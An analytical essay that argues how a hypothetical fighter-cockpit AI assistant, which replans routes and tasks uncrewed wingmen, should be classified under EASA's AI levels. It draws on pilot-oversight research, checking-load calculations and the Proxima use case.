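A fighter's version might compare the risk on the current route with the risk on the best alternative, and turn the aircraft when the difference was large enough. On the narrow reading, this could not be 2A, because the pilot had not made the decision. It would have to be classed as 2B, even if it could not share a picture of the situation with the pilot or renegotiate who did what, both of which EASA expects at that level. On the broad reading, it would be 2A, provided the pilot had enough time and information to check the turn and stop it.

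The broad reading is more convincing, because the narrow one conflicts with EASA's own landing example and puts simple systems in a level whose description they don't meet. The wording of the table is still a reason for caution, and an applicant who relied on the broad reading would have to justify it. When the test assistant replans the route, it qualifies on either reading because it always waits for the pilot to accept.

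### Is an accepted route still only advice?

A defender of 1B could point to EASA's radio frequency example, which stays at 1B even if the system tunes the radio once the pilot has agreed. The replanner also proposes a route, waits for the pilot's approval and then acts. If that approval means the suggested frequency counts only as advice, it is hard to see why the suggested route should not count as advice too.

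The best reason to treat flying a new route differently from tuning a radio is that it leaves the pilot more to oversee. Tuning a radio takes an instant, but flying a new route may take several minutes, during which the assistant steers the aircraft and the pilot has to watch for mistakes. The definition of "directed" implies an ongoing task of this kind, since it includes the ability to monitor the system and intervene. Some doubt remains because EASA doesn't draw this distinction and Issue 02 is inconsistent about automatic action at Level 1, but EASA's rule for doubtful cases favours 2A.

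The case for Level 1B is stronger if a conventional autopilot flies the route. EASA excludes from the classification any task assigned to a subsystem without machine learning, so if a learned model drew the route and a conventional autopilot flew it, only the drawing would count. According to its specification, the test assistant flies the route, but whether it uses a learned model to do so is not specified.

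However, EASA also tells applicants to classify the high-level task and not to split the system into small functions. For the pilot, the task is to get around the missile battery, which includes the flying. A developer who separated the planner from the autopilot just to obtain a lower level would have a weak case, but one who added a learned planner to an existing autopilot would have a reasonable case for 1B.

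### Whose goal the route serves

The objection to Level 2A is that the replanner does more than serve the pilot's goal. "Complete the mission and bring the aircraft home" is two goals, and in the worked example they conflict. The planner assigns a penalty to each minute of delay, and that penalty determines how much danger is acceptable for the sake of the mission. Scukins and colleagues left this trade-off to the operator, but a replanner that offers a single route makes it before the pilot sees anything.

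How much this matters depends on where the weights on risk and time come from. If the squadron sets them before take-off and the pilot can change them, they express the pilot's own goal in numbers. If they came from training, nobody in the cockpit chose them, and the pilot may not know what they are. A pilot who would never accept a 16.5% chance of being shot down to save three minutes could then accept the direct route because the assistant offered it.

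Even so, this doesn't amount to collaboration, which EASA describes under 2B as the user and the system working toward a shared goal and building a solution together. A planner with badly chosen weights serves the pilot's goal poorly, but that doesn't mean it shares a goal with the pilot. The hidden balance is a greater threat to the other requirement of 2A, that the pilot can cross-check every decision.

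A better display would solve much of the problem. If the assistant showed both routes with their risk, fuel and delay, the pilot could see that the southern route lowers the risk by 15 percentage points but takes three minutes longer and burns 400 kg more fuel. Most pilots could judge that trade-off in a few seconds. The check would be harder if the assistant chose randomly among good routes, because it would sometimes, by design, offer one that scored slightly worse. A pilot who saw only the numbers might take this for an error and switch to the best-scoring route every time, which would make the aircraft predictable again.

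## The case for Level 2B: pilot and assistant share the mission

The test assistant comes closest to Level 2B when it manages the uncrewed wingmen. A pilot who is evading a missile has little time to work out which wingman should jam which radar, and a plan made two minutes earlier may no longer work. To keep the plan up to date, the assistant has to make some choices without the pilot, and those choices have to fit what the pilot is doing.

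### From an intent to orders for the wingmen

Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has long studied how one fighter pilot could lead several uncrewed aircraft. It usually uses task-based guidance. Dudek and Schulte define this in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* as the pilot giving high-level tasks to software aboard the uncrewed aircraft, which works out the steps and carries them out. For example, the pilot orders a radar jammed but doesn't steer the aircraft that jams it.

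The doctoral thesis *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), from the same university, defines each task by four parts: its type, its object, its success condition, and settings such as altitude. A jamming task, for example, specifies the radar, the duration and type of jamming, and the flight altitude. The pilot can leave out some of these details, and the software fills them in.

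Some intents require several aircraft. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) call these team tasks in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, and their planning software breaks each one into tasks for single aircraft. If the test assistant's pilot wanted to get past a missile battery, the assistant might assign one wingman to jam the battery's radar and another to search for a second battery behind it.

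The assistant then has to decide which wingman does what. It rules out any that lack the right equipment or enough fuel, and puts a cost on each remaining pairing of wingman and task. The cost might combine flying time, fuel and the risk of losing the aircraft. If $c_{ij}$ is the cost of giving task $j$ to wingman $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 when that wingman gets the task and 0 otherwise, the assistant looks for the assignment that minimises

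$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where every task goes to exactly one wingman and no wingman has more than one task at a time. Here is an example with invented costs:

| | Jam the radar | Search for other radars |
|---|---|---|
| Wingman A | 4 | 2 |
| Wingman B | 9 | 3 |
| Wingman C | No jammer | 8 |

Wingman A has the lowest cost for both tasks. If the assistant assigned the lowest-cost pairing first, A would search and B would jam, at a total cost of 11. The best plan is for A to jam and B to search, at a total cost of 7. If A's jammer then fails, the best remaining plan is for the two to swap tasks, so a single fault changes what both aircraft are doing.

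A real planner also has to schedule the tasks. Heilemann and colleagues' planner keeps a timeline for each aircraft. When it inserts a new task, it delays the later tasks on that aircraft and any tasks on other aircraft that depend on them.

The result can still look wrong to a pilot. Dudek's scheduler mainly optimised for a short mission plan and did not account for each aircraft's heading. Pilots who ordered an attack on an air-defence site expected the job to go to a drone that was already in range and flying toward the site, but the scheduler sometimes chose another.

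### What pilots did with a planner

Heilemann and colleagues tested their planner in a fighter simulator with eight experienced German Air Force pilots, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. In the first experiment, they compared two ways of planning over four missions. In two missions, the pilots placed every task in the plan by hand. In the other two, the planner could choose the aircraft and adjusted the timing of the other tasks.

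The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task. This average excludes cases that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which were planned manually, so the full saving was probably larger. The difference was clearest when other tasks depended on the new one. Pilots made three planning errors by hand and two with the planner, too few to compare. But they took about 180 seconds on average to find and correct an error by hand, and about 20 seconds with the planner, which showed the conflict.

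The pilots used team tasks for 81% of the complex situations, which was 9.5 seconds faster on average than ordering each part separately. The planner divided these team tasks into 105 individual tasks, and the pilots reassigned only nine. The planner had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter, and the three pilots who reassigned them didn't want to do them.

These results suggest that pilots will let software divide up much of the work. They are weaker evidence of whether pilots would notice a bad plan, because the planner and drones were unrealistically reliable. Heilemann and colleagues recommend adding failures in future studies.

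Their most useful finding for the 2B case is that giving orders may take too long in time-critical situations, and the system may have to help create the plan. Schwerd and Schulte report that pilots chose a high level of automation when time was short and used low-level control to improve the automatic plans. A fixed division of work between pilot and assistant would suit only one of those uses.

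Accounts of flight trials and industrial plans are less informative about the level. MiGFlug's *One Pilot, One Fighter, One Drone Wingman* describes a trial at Edwards Air Force Base in which an F-22 commanded an MQ-20 Avenger drone, whose software interpreted the orders and carried them out using the drone's own sensors. *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, by Mehling, Viertler and Paul, describes a helicopter crew controlling an uncrewed aircraft by assigning it tasks, with variable automation. Airbus' *Manned and unmanned in seamless collaboration* covers the Remote Carriers, uncrewed aircraft planned for Europe's Future Combat Air System, and describes the pilot as "still in control". A drone that carries out a pilot's orders fits 2A at least as well as 2B, even if doing so takes a good deal of judgement.

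### Goals, tasks and who holds them

EASA describes teamwork between a person and a machine in terms of goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A goal is a predefined purpose the team works toward. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that contributes to the goal, at the highest level at which the person and the machine interact. A task is any discrete and complete activity within that cluster.

In EASA's example of 2B, the goal is to "manage flight profile" and the high-level task is to descend. The machine is responsible for speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Only one of them can have a given task at a time, but it can later pass to the other.

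The two halves of the descent affect each other. When the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft tends to speed up, and the machine has to respond. Wingman tasking can work the same way. Suppose the goal is to get past the air defences and the high-level task is to pass one battery under cover of jamming. The pilot flies the fighter and the assistant manages the jammers. If the pilot turns, a jammer may have to move, and if a jammer fails, the pilot may have to turn. This mutual dependence is the best reason to see the goal as shared. When the assistant flies an accepted route, by contrast, the pilot has little to do except supervise.

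The allocation scheme sets the limits of this arrangement. EASA's altitude system, for example, has no access to functions that don't affect altitude. The test assistant's scheme would include the wingmen's sensing and jamming, choosing a wingman for each job, and flying an accepted route. Weapon release is outside the scheme, which is fixed even at 2B, so the assistant couldn't take it over in flight, however busy the pilot became.

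In EASA's scheme, the allocation pattern can change from moment to moment. Under one of the objectives for collaboration, the system should be able to modify the pattern "and/or" accept a modification to it. The change may be large, as when a pilot tells the machine to handle communications for the rest of the flight, or small, as when a pilot busy on the radio asks it to run a check. A fighter pilot might similarly tell the assistant to manage all the wingmen until they are clear of the battery, or only to find another jammer.

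### Proxima, the virtual co-pilot

EASA found no compelling Level 2 example outside research to illustrate its new guidance, so a task force of its Scientific Committee invented one, called Proxima. Proxima is a virtual co-pilot for large transport aircraft flown by a single pilot. It is meant to allow the kind of teamwork that two pilots have in a cockpit now.

Proxima's main user is the pilot in command. The pilot's role stays much as it is in a larger crew, but Proxima can automate some decisions, which partly reduces the pilot's authority over certain tasks. Air traffic controllers also deal with Proxima and tell the pilot if they doubt that it is working properly.

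Proxima can configure the aircraft (for example, by lowering the landing gear), enter navigation instructions, handle communications, and identify and manage failures. It monitors both the pilot and the aircraft to decide how much help to give. It tracks the pilot's actions and what the displays show, and looks for relevant information that the pilot may lack. EASA lists many possible sensors for detecting overload, fatigue or incapacity, including eye trackers, cameras that read facial expressions, and devices that measure grip, sweat, and heart and brain activity.

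The pilot and Proxima can also talk to each other. EASA expects Proxima to ask and answer questions, explain itself, accept corrections, and argue or negotiate over what to do.

In the detailed scenario, a flight from Paris to Frankfurt is on approach when the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to continue to landing, which now requires constant manual flying. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and, depending on what it detects, may interpret information, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or speak to air traffic control. EASA chose such scenarios to keep the pilot busy, which makes them a good comparison for a fighter pilot under attack.

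EASA places Proxima at 2B for three reasons. First, Proxima shares goals and tasks with the pilot. Second, it can use natural language, and it makes decisions and carries out actions that the pilot oversees and can override. Third, it has some authority over decisions, shares situation awareness, and adjusts strategies and the division of tasks in real time.

The use case is still a sketch. Its paragraph on expected benefits mentions helping a pilot confirm a radio frequency heard over poor audio, which seems to belong to the radio example. EASA presents Proxima as what 2B systems might do at their "maximum potential", so an assistant could do much less than Proxima and still belong at 2B.

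### How closely wingman tasking matches

| Proxima | The test assistant with its wingmen | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Shares goals with the pilot | Manages jamming and sensing while the pilot flies the same mission | Good |
| Makes decisions that the pilot can override | Chooses which wingman does a job | Good if it acts without waiting for approval |
| Shares situation awareness | Combines sensor data and shows the pilot a threat picture | Partial |
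| Changes the division of tasks in real time | Changes the wingmen's tasks in real time | Disputed |
| Converses in natural language | Not specified | Unclear |
| Monitors the pilot's workload and health | Not specified | Poor |

The lack of conversation may matter least. EASA calls communication "paramount" for collaboration, but its objectives for spoken language apply only if a system uses speech. Dudek let pilots task drones through timeline-based touchscreen menus, touchscreen gestures, voice, or a combination of gaze and buttons. In one study the pilots mostly used the timeline and hardly used voice or gaze, although they had less training in those two. A fighter pilot and an assistant could probably exchange a good deal of information through a display.

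Without monitoring of the pilot, the assistant would need another way to detect that the pilot was too busy to manage the wingmen. The pilot could press a button, or the assistant could use signs such as a missile warning or a hard turn. These are cruder than Proxima's sensors but might be enough for a handover.

Authority is a more serious problem for the 2B case. The comparison with Proxima fails if the assistant has to wait for the pilot to approve each reassignment. Level 2 also requires that the pilot be able to intervene in every action, which is less certain here than in Proxima's case because the wingmen may be many kilometres away.

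Acting without approval may not be enough for 2B either. Issue 02 also includes an automatic taxiing system, developed with Boeing, which steers an airliner along a route the crew has confirmed. The system reads clearances back to ground control without waiting for the crew's approval. EASA concedes that this gives the system some authority, as at 2B, but still classifies it as 2A because it matches 2A in every other respect. This is hard to reconcile with EASA's rule that a system takes the highest level it meets. If overall resemblance counts, though, the test assistant also needs the other main features of 2B, above all a division of tasks that can change in flight.

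### Whose tasks change hands?

The most damaging objection is that swapping tasks among wingmen doesn't change the allocation pattern between the pilot and the assistant. When one wingman's jammer fails and the assistant gives the job to another, the assistant is responsible for the jamming before and after. It could do this a hundred times in one flight under a simple, predefined rule that it manages the wingmen and the pilot does everything else. That would be Level 2A on the broad reading of "directed decision".

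Heilemann and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe the software aboard the drones as a tool that carries out orders, while the planner in the cockpit can also be the pilot's partner, able to take the initiative and help with the plan. A pilot can therefore have very capable drones without sharing the planning with a machine.

The best reply is that managing the wingmen is itself a task that can pass between the pilot and the assistant. In a quiet part of the mission, the pilot might choose which wingman searches and which one jams. When a missile is launched, the assistant takes over those choices, and the pilot takes them back once the danger has passed. The assistant moves jobs among the wingmen while it is in charge, but the job of managing them has also moved between person and machine, as EASA's definition requires.

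The nine tasks that pilots moved in Munich offer some support for this. Heilemann and colleagues' planner could assign tasks to the fighter as well as to the drones, so its plan divided work between the pilot and the machines. The three pilots changed that division when they passed those tasks to drones, and the planner accepted the change. EASA's objective allows for a system that only accepts modifications, so this ability might satisfy it.

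The reply is weaker if the handover follows a fixed rule. Suppose the assistant always takes over the wingmen when a missile warning sounds and gives them back when it stops. The designers would have set the pattern in advance, much as they might give an altitude system different tasks in climb and cruise, and the system could remain at 2A. The pattern would be easier to call dynamic if the pilot could keep one wingman and hand over the others, or take back the jamming halfway through. EASA lists allocation that responds to the situation among the features to consider for 2B, but it doesn't say exactly where a predefined pattern ends.

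An assistant therefore qualifies as Level 2B if it can take over and return the management of the wingmen as the pilot's needs change, and if it and the pilot share an adequate picture of the situation. Reassigning tasks among aircraft it already controls is not enough. The test assistant's specification allows either behaviour, so the developer would have to define which is intended in the concept of operations.

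### Leaving the initiative with the pilot

A developer might prefer not to build the 2B version. Dudek considered an assistant that could propose tasks or assign them on its own initiative. Earlier research suggested that such an assistant could improve performance and situation awareness and reduce the pilot's workload. However, pilots sometimes found its suggestions unnecessary or contrary to their own goals, and then had to put effort into correcting the assistant.

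Dudek chose a design in which the pilot starts every task. The software helps complete the order, picks an aircraft if the pilot hasn't, and points out problems or better options. It would probably be 2A on EASA's scale because it acts only at the pilot's request, even though its feedback on the pilot's plan resembles collaboration. If a jammer failed, for example, the pilot would have to order a replacement.

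Fighter pilots tested this system in four simulator studies. In one, six pilots led three drones against two ballistic missile launchers. The pilots rated the approach favourably overall but criticised the drones' grasp of tactics. They wanted the software to object when an order put the mission at risk, and otherwise to let them adjust how much it criticised. Another study suggested that criticism could help pilots notice the system's errors, but an assistant that criticised took more of their time than one that only made proposals.

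Dudek's results also contain some evidence for giving the assistant more initiative. In one study, the researchers recorded 22 cases in which pilots didn't use a function that would have suited their purpose. In two of these, the pilots didn't want to give up control over which aircraft got the job. In ten, they hadn't thought of the function. Dudek suggests that limited training or a high workload may explain this, but couldn't tell which mattered more. If workload was the main cause, an assistant that waits for the pilot to ask would give less help when workload is high, which is when the pilot most needs it.

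## The case for Level 3A, or for no single level

A pilot who is too busy to manage the wingmen may also be too busy to supervise the assistant that manages them. If the assistant makes choices that the pilot can't stop, it no longer meets the conditions for Level 2 and may belong at Level 3A, where the machine decides and acts and a person steps in when alerted. Giving the assistant a single level could also be a mistake, since the pilot's authority over it may change several times in one mission.

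### The drone fleet and the wingmen

EASA calls the user's ability to intervene in every decision "and/or" action a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. At Level 3A, the user can override the machine only where safety or security requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The operator presumably does not intervene between alerts.

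Like the drone operator, a fighter pilot with uncrewed wingmen is responsible for several aircraft and can't watch them all closely. The pilot has less attention to spare than the operator while also flying an aircraft. Sitting in a cockpit doesn't rule out 3A, because EASA gives "a pilot in the cockpit" as an example of the user when it describes the limited oversight that separates 3A from 2B.

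However, the drone fleet is a 3A system because its operator has limited power to intervene, not because of the number of aircraft. The test assistant's pilot can look at any wingman and change its task, as long as the radio works and there is time, even if the pilot rarely does so. An argument for 3A therefore has to identify something that takes this power away.

The comparison also makes the pilot's position look safer than it is. Ending a civil drone's flight will often remove the danger, but recalling a wingman that is jamming a missile battery's radar could expose the fighter to the missiles. A pilot who can only intervene after an alert may find that any intervention makes things worse.

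### Wingmen out of contact

The pilot most clearly loses the power to intervene when the radio link to the wingman is cut. An enemy may jam the link, a hill may block it, or the pilot may stop transmitting to avoid revealing the fighter's position. In each case the pilot can't see what the wingman is doing or give it a new order.

Level 3A doesn't quite describe this situation either. A 3A user can override the machine after an alert, but while the link is down, neither the alert nor the override can get through. The wingman is then closer to 3B, where no user can intervene. EASA says that, for now, the boundary between 3A and 3B depends only on whether there is a user in the loop of operations. The pilot is still leading the mission and may be in contact with the other wingmen, so 3A is the better description of the system as a whole.

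The assistant's level depends largely on what the wingman does next. Flying home along a route stored before take-off would not raise it, because conventional software can do this and EASA leaves functions without machine learning out of the classification. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed automatic return to base after a loss of communications among the proven capabilities that the US military was underusing.

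The wingman might instead finish the task it already has. The pilot could have rejected that task while the link worked, but can't stop it now. An applicant could argue that this still meets the prerequisite for Level 2, because "and/or" allows control over the decision without control over the action. That reading is generous, and it becomes less convincing the longer the wingman is out of contact.

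If the wingman chooses new tasks for itself, perhaps by leaving one radar to jam another, the pilot controls neither the decision nor the action. A learned model that did this would be hard to classify as Level 2. But if the test assistant runs on a computer in the fighter, it loses contact with the wingman when the pilot does. Software aboard the wingman then selects the new tasks, which affects the assistant's level only if that software is part of the same system.

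A fighter programme can't dismiss lost contact as a rare fault. The Defense Science Board noted that most experience with US uncrewed systems came from places where nobody challenged American control of the air, and it named jamming among the vulnerabilities that needed more attention. EASA wants the concept of operations to include scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected, and for this assistant those should include a jammed link.

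### How many changes can a pilot check?

Speed can weaken the pilot's control even when the radio works. The following calculation is an illustration and is not part of EASA's guidance. Suppose there are $N$ wingmen, the assistant changes each one's task every $T$ seconds on average, and the pilot needs $c$ seconds to check one change. The pilot's checking load is

$$L = \frac{N \times c}{T}.$$

The load is the share of the pilot's time that checking every change would take. If the assistant makes a change for each of four wingmen every 30 seconds, and each check takes 10 seconds, the load is 1.33 and the pilot falls steadily behind. In five minutes the assistant makes 40 changes, and a pilot who did nothing else could check 30 of them. With two wingmen the load is 0.67, and the pilot can in principle keep up.

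In practice, 0.67 is still too high for someone who is flying a fighter. A pilot who could spend a quarter of the time on checking would need each of the two wingmen to keep its task for at least 80 seconds. The changes won't arrive evenly either. If they come at random, a standard formula from queueing theory puts the average wait before the pilot can start a check at

$$\frac{L \times c}{2(1-L)},$$

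which is 10 seconds for two wingmen. The pilot would then finish checking a change 20 seconds after the assistant made it, on average, and by that time the wingman may be about to get another task.

Level 2A requires "directed" oversight, in which the user must be able to cross-check every decision. A load above 1 rules this out. With four wingmen, the pilot has to leave at least a quarter of the decisions unchecked. The pilot can still check any particular decision, but it would be strange to call that full authority.

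The "supervised" oversight that Level 2B requires is still possible at a load above 1, because the pilot doesn't have to check every decision and needs to intervene only when something looks wrong. If the pilot glances at each change for one second and fully checks one in ten, each change takes two seconds on average.

| Wingmen | Load if the pilot checks every change | Load if the pilot glances at every change and checks one in ten |
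|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 0.53 |

This only works if a glance is enough to spot the changes that need attention. The pilot must know what the wingmen are doing and why, which is a good practical reason for EASA to require shared situation awareness at 2B. An assistant with a load above 1 and no shared situation awareness would fit neither 2A nor 2B. Under the rule for doubtful cases, it would be classified as at least 2B, and as 3A if the pilot could not realistically tell which changes to stop.

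Supervision also fails if an action is over before the pilot can stop it, regardless of how much the pilot has to check. A jammer may have to retune within a fraction of a second when a radar changes frequency, and no pilot could intervene in each retuning. But this doesn't make every automatic jammer a Level 3 system. EASA warns that dividing a system into low-level functions can produce too high a level, because the user isn't supposed to supervise some of those functions. The pilot can stop the jamming as a whole, which is probably enough supervision to keep the jammer below Level 3.

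Reassigning a wingman is harder to treat as a detail of this kind. When the assistant moves a wingman from searching to jamming, part of the sky goes unwatched, and the pilot may want to fly differently. Such reassignments should count as more than details, and the pilot should have time to stop them.

### Oversight by alert in the 2026 draft

A developer could also build a 3A assistant deliberately. If four wingmen produce too many changes for the pilot to follow, the display might show only those the assistant classifies as risky. The pilot, much like the operator of the drone fleet, would then know about a problem only when the assistant flagged it, even if the wingmen behaved exactly as before and the radio worked perfectly.

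Guidance for such a system exists only in Proposed Issue 03, which EASA wrote partly for operations with a remote or absent user. The test assistant's pilot is unusual in being aboard one aircraft and remote from the others. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes Level 3 systems as operating with "limited or no real-time" intervention by the user, a description that would fit the filtered display.

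Of the two kinds of Level 3 oversight that mefby finds in the draft, remote oversight is the closer match, because it relies on alerts. However, it works only if the alerts are right, and a model that both reassigns the wingmen and selects which changes to flag may fail to flag its worst mistakes. For example, a model whose training data lacked a certain type of radar might send a wingman too close to one and fail to classify the move as risky.

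Delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring, could reduce that problem. Aboard a wingman, the monitor might prevent the aircraft from leaving an agreed area or jamming a friendly radar, and it would keep working without a radio link. The monitor would make a Level 3 assistant safer, but the assistant would remain at Level 3 because the pilot still couldn't intervene.

mefby reports that EASA designed both kinds to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. That requirement doesn't bind a purely military system, but a defence ministry would face the same practical question. In its conference paper, EASA suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. If a monitor on the wingman fails to stop a bad decision while the pilot is out of contact, it is not obvious that the pilot should answer for it.

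The test assistant stays within Level 2 as long as the pilot can see each reassignment and has time to reverse it. It moves to Level 3A if its learned software gives new tasks to wingmen the pilot can't reach, if it acts too quickly for the pilot to stop important changes, or if the pilot sees only the changes it flags.

### The argument against any fixed level

Within ten minutes, the assistant might recommend a turn, fly a route that the pilot has accepted, take over the wingmen and lose contact with one of them. These could be examples of 1B, 2A, 2B and 3A respectively. The assistant could also do some of them at once, such as flying the route while managing the wingmen. Classifying the whole system as 2B or 3A therefore gives little information about what the pilot can control at a given moment.

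In 2012, the Defense Science Board recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using "levels of autonomy" for uncrewed systems, after reviewing many studies of such levels that the department had funded. A mission involves many functions, often at the same time, and people and computers may divide the work differently in each, so a system can be at more than one level at once. The board also thought that levels made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator.

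It attributed part of the problem to a misreading of Thomas Sheridan, who later co-wrote the 2000 paper on which EASA based its scale. Sheridan's early levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a particular time. Developers often applied them to a whole vehicle and treated each level as a stage harder to reach than the one before.

The board instead wanted designers to examine how autonomy affects people at different points in the chain of command, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what designers give up when they add autonomy. For instance, a system that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer works.

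In one of its examples, planners badly misjudged the demands that US drones would place on people. They expected the drones to fly about 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85, with more complex sensor coverage, and a single patrol often needed 170 people to support it. The board explained that new capability encourages decision-makers to push a system to its limits. A commander who sees one pilot manage four wingmen may ask for eight, which would double the checking load while the assistant's official level stayed the same.

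According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called one-dimensional scales of automation oversimplified, outdated and potentially dangerous. Such scales assume that more automation means less human involvement. Shneiderman proposed rating automation and human control separately, so that a design could score highly on both.

This applies only partly to EASA's scale, which lists the machine's function and the user's authority in separate columns. But the scale pairs each function with a fixed degree of user authority, so it has no separate level for an assistant that reassigns wingmen very quickly while giving the pilot unusually good ways to stop it.

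HUCAN, a European research project on certifying highly automated air traffic systems, provides more direct evidence. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, describes how the project applied EASA's levels and a six-level scale from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, to four use cases involving flexible airspace and capacity. The classification was ambiguous in places, especially for decision support and for detection and prediction. The same functions make the boundary between 1A and 1B hard to draw for the fighter's threat list.

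Lanzi and colleagues regard the level of automation as a key factor in certification because it helps regulators match the work to the risk. They did not conclude that regulators should drop the levels. In a later paper on the same project, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues present a method for validating advanced automation and a set of preliminary guidelines based partly on an analysis of gaps in EASA's guidance.

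### Why EASA keeps the level fixed

EASA anticipated the objection and distinguishes its AI levels from automation scales, on which a system can move up or down when the flight enters a new phase or something fails. An AI level is set by the system's highest capability and stays fixed, which gives all fields of aviation a consistent reference.

The level helps determine which objectives apply, and therefore how much work the developer must do before the system enters service. If the assistant can take over the wingmen for even two minutes of a two-hour flight, the pilot needs the safeguards of 2B during those two minutes, and the developer has to build and test them in advance. It would make little sense to require less just because the assistant only gives advice for the rest of the flight.

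The level doesn't have to describe the mission, because the concept of operations does that, scenario by scenario. This is a good answer to the complaint that a fixed level misdescribes the mission. The scenario descriptions also cover much of what the Defense Science Board wanted designers to make explicit. The board was advising on how to design and buy military systems, and even if a scale is useless for design, it may still help in deciding how much evidence to demand.

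Some of EASA's wording sounds more like an automation scale than a set of static levels. Its explanation of how to divide tasks refers to the "migration" of a system between 2A, 2B and 3A, and a 3A user may regain authority during the operation. Regaining authority is compatible with a static level if 3A marks the most authority the machine can ever hold. A 3A assistant could then spend most of a mission working much as a 2B system would.

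The fixed level has a drawback. If the assistant's learned software could choose new tasks for wingmen during a few minutes of lost contact, the whole assistant would be 3A, and EASA's only guidance for it would be a draft. A developer could avoid this by making every wingman fly home when its link failed. That might be the safer choice in peacetime, but in combat it would let an enemy remove the wingmen from the fight by jamming their radios.

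A single level also does not describe how control passes between the pilot and the system. Lanzi and colleagues found that liability risks were particularly relevant where a system switches between full automation and collaboration with a person, and called for clear protocols and timely human intervention. A wingman that regains contact after four minutes alone may have changed targets, used up fuel or lost its jammer, and the pilot needs to know this before giving it another order. The developer has to design how the pilot learns this, whether the assistant is 2B or 3A.

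## When advice becomes the machine's decision or action

A small change to the cockpit controls can move the test assistant from Level 1B to Level 2A. The assistant only gives advice if the pilot has to fly a recommended turn by hand, but it acts without approval if it flies the turn unless the pilot stops it. The display and the underlying model may be identical in both cases. EASA places a design between these two in both levels.

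### Five ways to turn away from a missile

Suppose the missile battery in the test assistant's scenario fires, and the assistant calculates that a hard turn to the south gives the fighter the best chance of escape. The developer could connect that result to the aircraft in five ways:

- List of options: the display shows several headings with the predicted outcome of each, and the pilot picks one and flies it.
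- Single recommendation: the display shows only the turn to the south, which the pilot flies or ignores.
- Button press: the assistant proposes the turn and flies it once the pilot presses a button.
- Veto window: the assistant announces the turn and flies it after five seconds unless the pilot objects.
- Immediate execution: the assistant starts the turn at once and alerts the pilot, who can take back the controls.

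These designs match the middle of Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists all ten, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. The levels between include separate steps for suggesting one option, carrying it out if the human approves, allowing the human a limited time to veto it, and acting first and reporting afterwards. EASA's scale has fewer levels, so a single boundary has to fall somewhere among these steps.

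| Design | If the pilot does nothing | Level | How clear EASA's text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | The aircraft flies on | 1B | Clear |
| Single recommendation | The aircraft flies on | 1B | Clear |
| Button press | The aircraft flies on | 1B or 2A | Contradictory |
| Veto window | The aircraft turns after five seconds | 2A, or 2B on the narrow reading of "directed decision" | Clear only that it is above 1B |
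| Immediate execution | The aircraft turns at once | As for the veto window, or 3A if the override comes too late to help | Clear only that it is above 1B |

The first two designs are level 1B because the pilot chooses the heading and flies the turn. A pilot shown one heading instead of eight has less information but the same authority.

Even so, Kirwan classifies COMBI, an assistant that offers a list of options, as "2A/2B". HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation, developed COMBI for airline crews whose destination has closed. Kirwan reports that it finds up to three suitable airports in less than a minute, a search that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The crew selects one and can question COMBI's choices. Kirwan chose "2A/2B" because the crew and the assistant negotiate to some degree. Under EASA's text, negotiation is a feature of Level 2B, but Level 2 still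 requires an automatic decision or action. Unless COMBI also acts on the crew's selection, 1B looks like the better classification.

### Two answers for the button press

In the third design, the pilot makes the decision and the assistant carries it out. Issue 02 is inconsistent about how to classify this. EASA first writes that support to decision-making implies that only the user implements the chosen action. In a note directly below, EASA says that automatic action is possible at Level 1, depending on the concept of operations, and that it is irrelevant to the level. In the next paragraph, EASA assigns the automatic implementation of a course of action to Level 2A "even when the decision is taken by the end user".

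On one reading, the level depends only on who makes the decision. The pilot decides to turn by pressing the button, and the assistant never acts without that approval, so the design would be 1B. This fits the note and EASA's radio example, which stays at 1B even if the system enters the accepted frequency itself. But it gives no reason to put EASA's approach assistant at 2A, since that system also acts only on the pilot's decision.

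Under the other reading, the action also affects the classification. The design is then 2A, like the approach assistant, because the assistant flies the turn. This fits the table of levels, which includes automatic action in the function of a 2A system. But the radio system that enters the frequency should then be 2A as well, and the note would apply to almost nothing.

No reading fits every passage, but two of EASA's worked examples support the second. One is the automatic taxiing system, which operates the thrust, steering and brakes once the crew has confirmed the route and switched it on. This is the same arrangement as the button-press design, but on the ground. EASA's first reason for classifying the system as 2A is that it controls the aircraft and is therefore not advisory.

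The other is a landing aid from Daedalean. It uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway, then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA classifies it as 1A because it offers information without suggesting an action. Linking it to an autopilot would trigger a new classification, "probably up to Level 2, or even higher", even though the neural network would be unchanged.

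EASA expects that linking the landing aid to a conventional autopilot will raise the aid's level, even though the autopilot has no learned model. This also weakens the argument that the route replanner stays at 1B if a conventional autopilot does the flying.

The radio example differs from these two cases in its effect on the flight, which matters for a fighter. In EASA's example, the system tunes a standby frequency, which the pilot normally still has to select before using it, so entering it automatically has no immediate effect on the flight. A hard turn slows the aircraft and may bring it within reach of another battery.

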